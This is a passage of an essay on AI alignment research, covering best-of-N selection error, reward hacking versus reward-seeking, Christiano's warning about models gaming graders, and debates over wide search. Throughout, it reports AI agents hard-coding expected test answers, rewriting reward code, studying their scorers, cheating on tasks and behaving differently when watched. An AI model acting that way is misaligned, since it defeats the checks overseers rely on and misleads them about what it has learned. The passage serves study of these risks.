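A checker that never makes mistakes removes this reason for limiting the search. A perfect proof checker won't accept an invalid proof, however many attempts it checks. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that selecting answers with an exact checker can also reduce failures much faster than selecting them with a reward model. With an exact checker and independent attempts, doubling the number of attempts, N, squares the chance of failure, so two doublings reduce it from 10% to 1% and then to 0.01%. With an imperfect reward model, the chance of failure may fall only as a power of N. If it fell in proportion to 1/N, the same two doublings would reduce it from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%.

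When answers vary in quality instead of being right or wrong, even perfect evaluation brings diminishing returns. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of N answers is on average at most

$$\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

standard deviations better than a typical answer, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to best-of-N sampling. Going from a thousand answers to a million raises this ceiling only from 3.7 to 5.3.

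With an imperfect checker, more attempts at a hard problem can do harm. According to *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), when a model hardly ever writes a good answer, the chance of accepting a bad one rises with the number of attempts, until there are enough attempts to produce a good one. Suppose that a checker accepts 2% of wrong answers, and an agent makes 100 attempts at a problem that has no solution. The chance that the checker accepts at least one of them is

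$$1-0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

Exact checkers exist for only some problems. Lean can verify a proof, but no program can verify that a new law will have the effects its supporters want. For plans like that, agents will have to rely on judgement, and wide searches will keep finding plans that they mistakenly judge to be good.

### Fooling an examiner and fooling oneself

In best-of-N experiments, the model that writes the answers never sees the ratings, and the software that picks the highest-rated one has no aims. The experiments therefore provide evidence about selection error, but not about whether trained agents try to get high ratings. That may depend on whether the ratings come from an outside grader or from the agent's own judgement.

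AI agents do sometimes target outside graders. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported that agents in a hacking incident most often said they joined in to learn how their scorer worked (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). This doesn't settle whether agents exploit the evaluations they make themselves. A student who steals exam answers wants to fool the examiner, but he doesn't believe he has learned the subject, and he needs an accurate view of his own plan to get away with it.

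An agent's stated reasons don't reveal its final aim either. It might want a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, or it might just be repeating a pattern that training has strengthened. Turner distinguishes between finding an unintended way to score well and seeking the reward signal itself. An agent that hard-codes the answers the tests expect, instead of writing a working program, has found an unintended way to score well, whereas one that rewrites the code that calculates its reward because it wants a higher number is seeking the reward signal.

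Turner thinks almost all the behavior people have observed is the use of unintended shortcuts. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model gradually towards changing its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models are trained on text about reward before anyone starts rewarding them, so rewarding them could strengthen thoughts about getting it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts that the writer Gwern went further and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of training methods.

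Turner has proposed a test that could help settle this. An agent would repeatedly choose between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting the reward. If it usually chose the reward, across many kinds of task and without being told to, that would be good evidence against his view.

Training with an outside grader might also damage an agent's own judgement. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that reward can favour motivated reasoning even when nobody grades the reasoning. If an agent scores higher when it takes a shortcut, and takes the shortcut more often after persuading itself that the user wants this, then rewarding the score would strengthen the self-persuasion, and the agent would resemble the person who justifies a golden laptop as a way to help the economy.

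Baum's argument is an analysis of incentives, so it shows how training could corrupt an agent's judgement, but not how often it does. Researchers could test for this by asking an agent to predict the real results of its plans at several stages of training. If its scores rose while its predictions became more optimistic and less accurate, training would be having this effect.

Turner expects agents that can think about their own thinking to resist this kind of error. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, he argues that an agent's values guide its search but are not what it is trying to satisfy, so the agent would avoid anything likely to fool it, as he thinks people do. To do this, the agent, like a person, would still have to recognize the danger.

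Shah described how a search could put pressure on an agent's own values even if the agent didn't want to fool itself. In the example, an agent that wants diamonds thinks of a cheaper way to make them that leaves some impurities. It owns so many factories that a saving of 0.001% is enormous, so it has good reason to look for more changes like this. With each one, it has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. The commenter who favoured agents aimed at diamonds replied that this agent would try to avoid such mistakes, for example by refusing doubtful changes, while a grader-optimizer would seek them out. Both could be right, since an agent can try to avoid errors while its search keeps producing new opportunities to make them.

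### Christiano's warning about grading

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings, gave a series of lectures in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) paraphrases him and Geoffrey Hinton as warning that this training rewards models for high scores without teaching them to want to help, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano also said that models already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026).

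The agents' interest in their scorer supports this warning. However, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Developers may have fixed the flaws in their graders, the models may have better aims, or they may more often recognize when someone is watching. The rate of cheating alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

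Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

His warning is compatible with much of what Turner says. A model can learn to game its graders without valuing reward for its own sake or deceiving itself. Such a model would still be dangerous, because its developers rely on those graders to find out what it has learned.

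### As much search as a society

Wei Dai found the human case less reassuring, because people are the best existing example of the minds Turner describes, and they still come up with dangerous ideas and believe them. Each person searches only a little, but across a whole society this happens often. Dai argued that an AI system as capable as a society might need to search as much as one, and might be just as prone to dangerous ideas. The risk could be greater if the system searched more widely than a society does, or if dangerous ideas were more common in areas far from its training.

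The system could also lack a protection that societies have, which is judges with different weaknesses. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one idea in a million is a convincing disaster. A judge who considers a million ideas then has a 63% chance of meeting at least one. If a second judge with different weaknesses rejects 99% of these disasters, the chance that any gets through falls to about 1%. An exact copy of the first judge would tend to accept the same disasters, so the chance may stay near 63%. These figures are invented, but a system made of many copies of one model does face this problem. People share some weaknesses too, but probably fewer than copies do.

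Dai also expected competition to favour wide search, because a system that looks for the best plan should beat an otherwise equal one that doesn't. Turner thought this was backwards. He argued that searching through every possible plan wastes effort, including effort spent protecting one's judgement from the misleading plans it turns up.

The best-of-N results partly support each of them. In most combinations, the highest-rated answers were worth choosing, so developers would have reason to generate more answers. Where the reward model's highest ratings were wrong, generating fewer answers worked better. Developers may not know which case applies, particularly if the flaw appears only when they generate more answers than they have tested.

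We also don't know whether an AI system would need to search as much as a society does to match it. The best chess players De Groot studied found good moves sooner than amateurs did, without considering many more moves. A system with equally good first ideas might need to search far less. The Fermat project gives mixed evidence, because its agents wasted few of their theorems but a great deal of other work, and they had a published proof to follow.

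Researchers could test Dai's argument more directly by giving agents increasingly large search budgets on problems whose results only the researchers could check. The agents would rate their own plans and choose one. If the chosen plans kept improving as the budgets grew, wide search would look safer than Dai fears, at least up to the largest budget tested. If the ratings kept rising while the results got worse, honest aims would not have been enough to keep the agents from choosing bad plans they had overrated.
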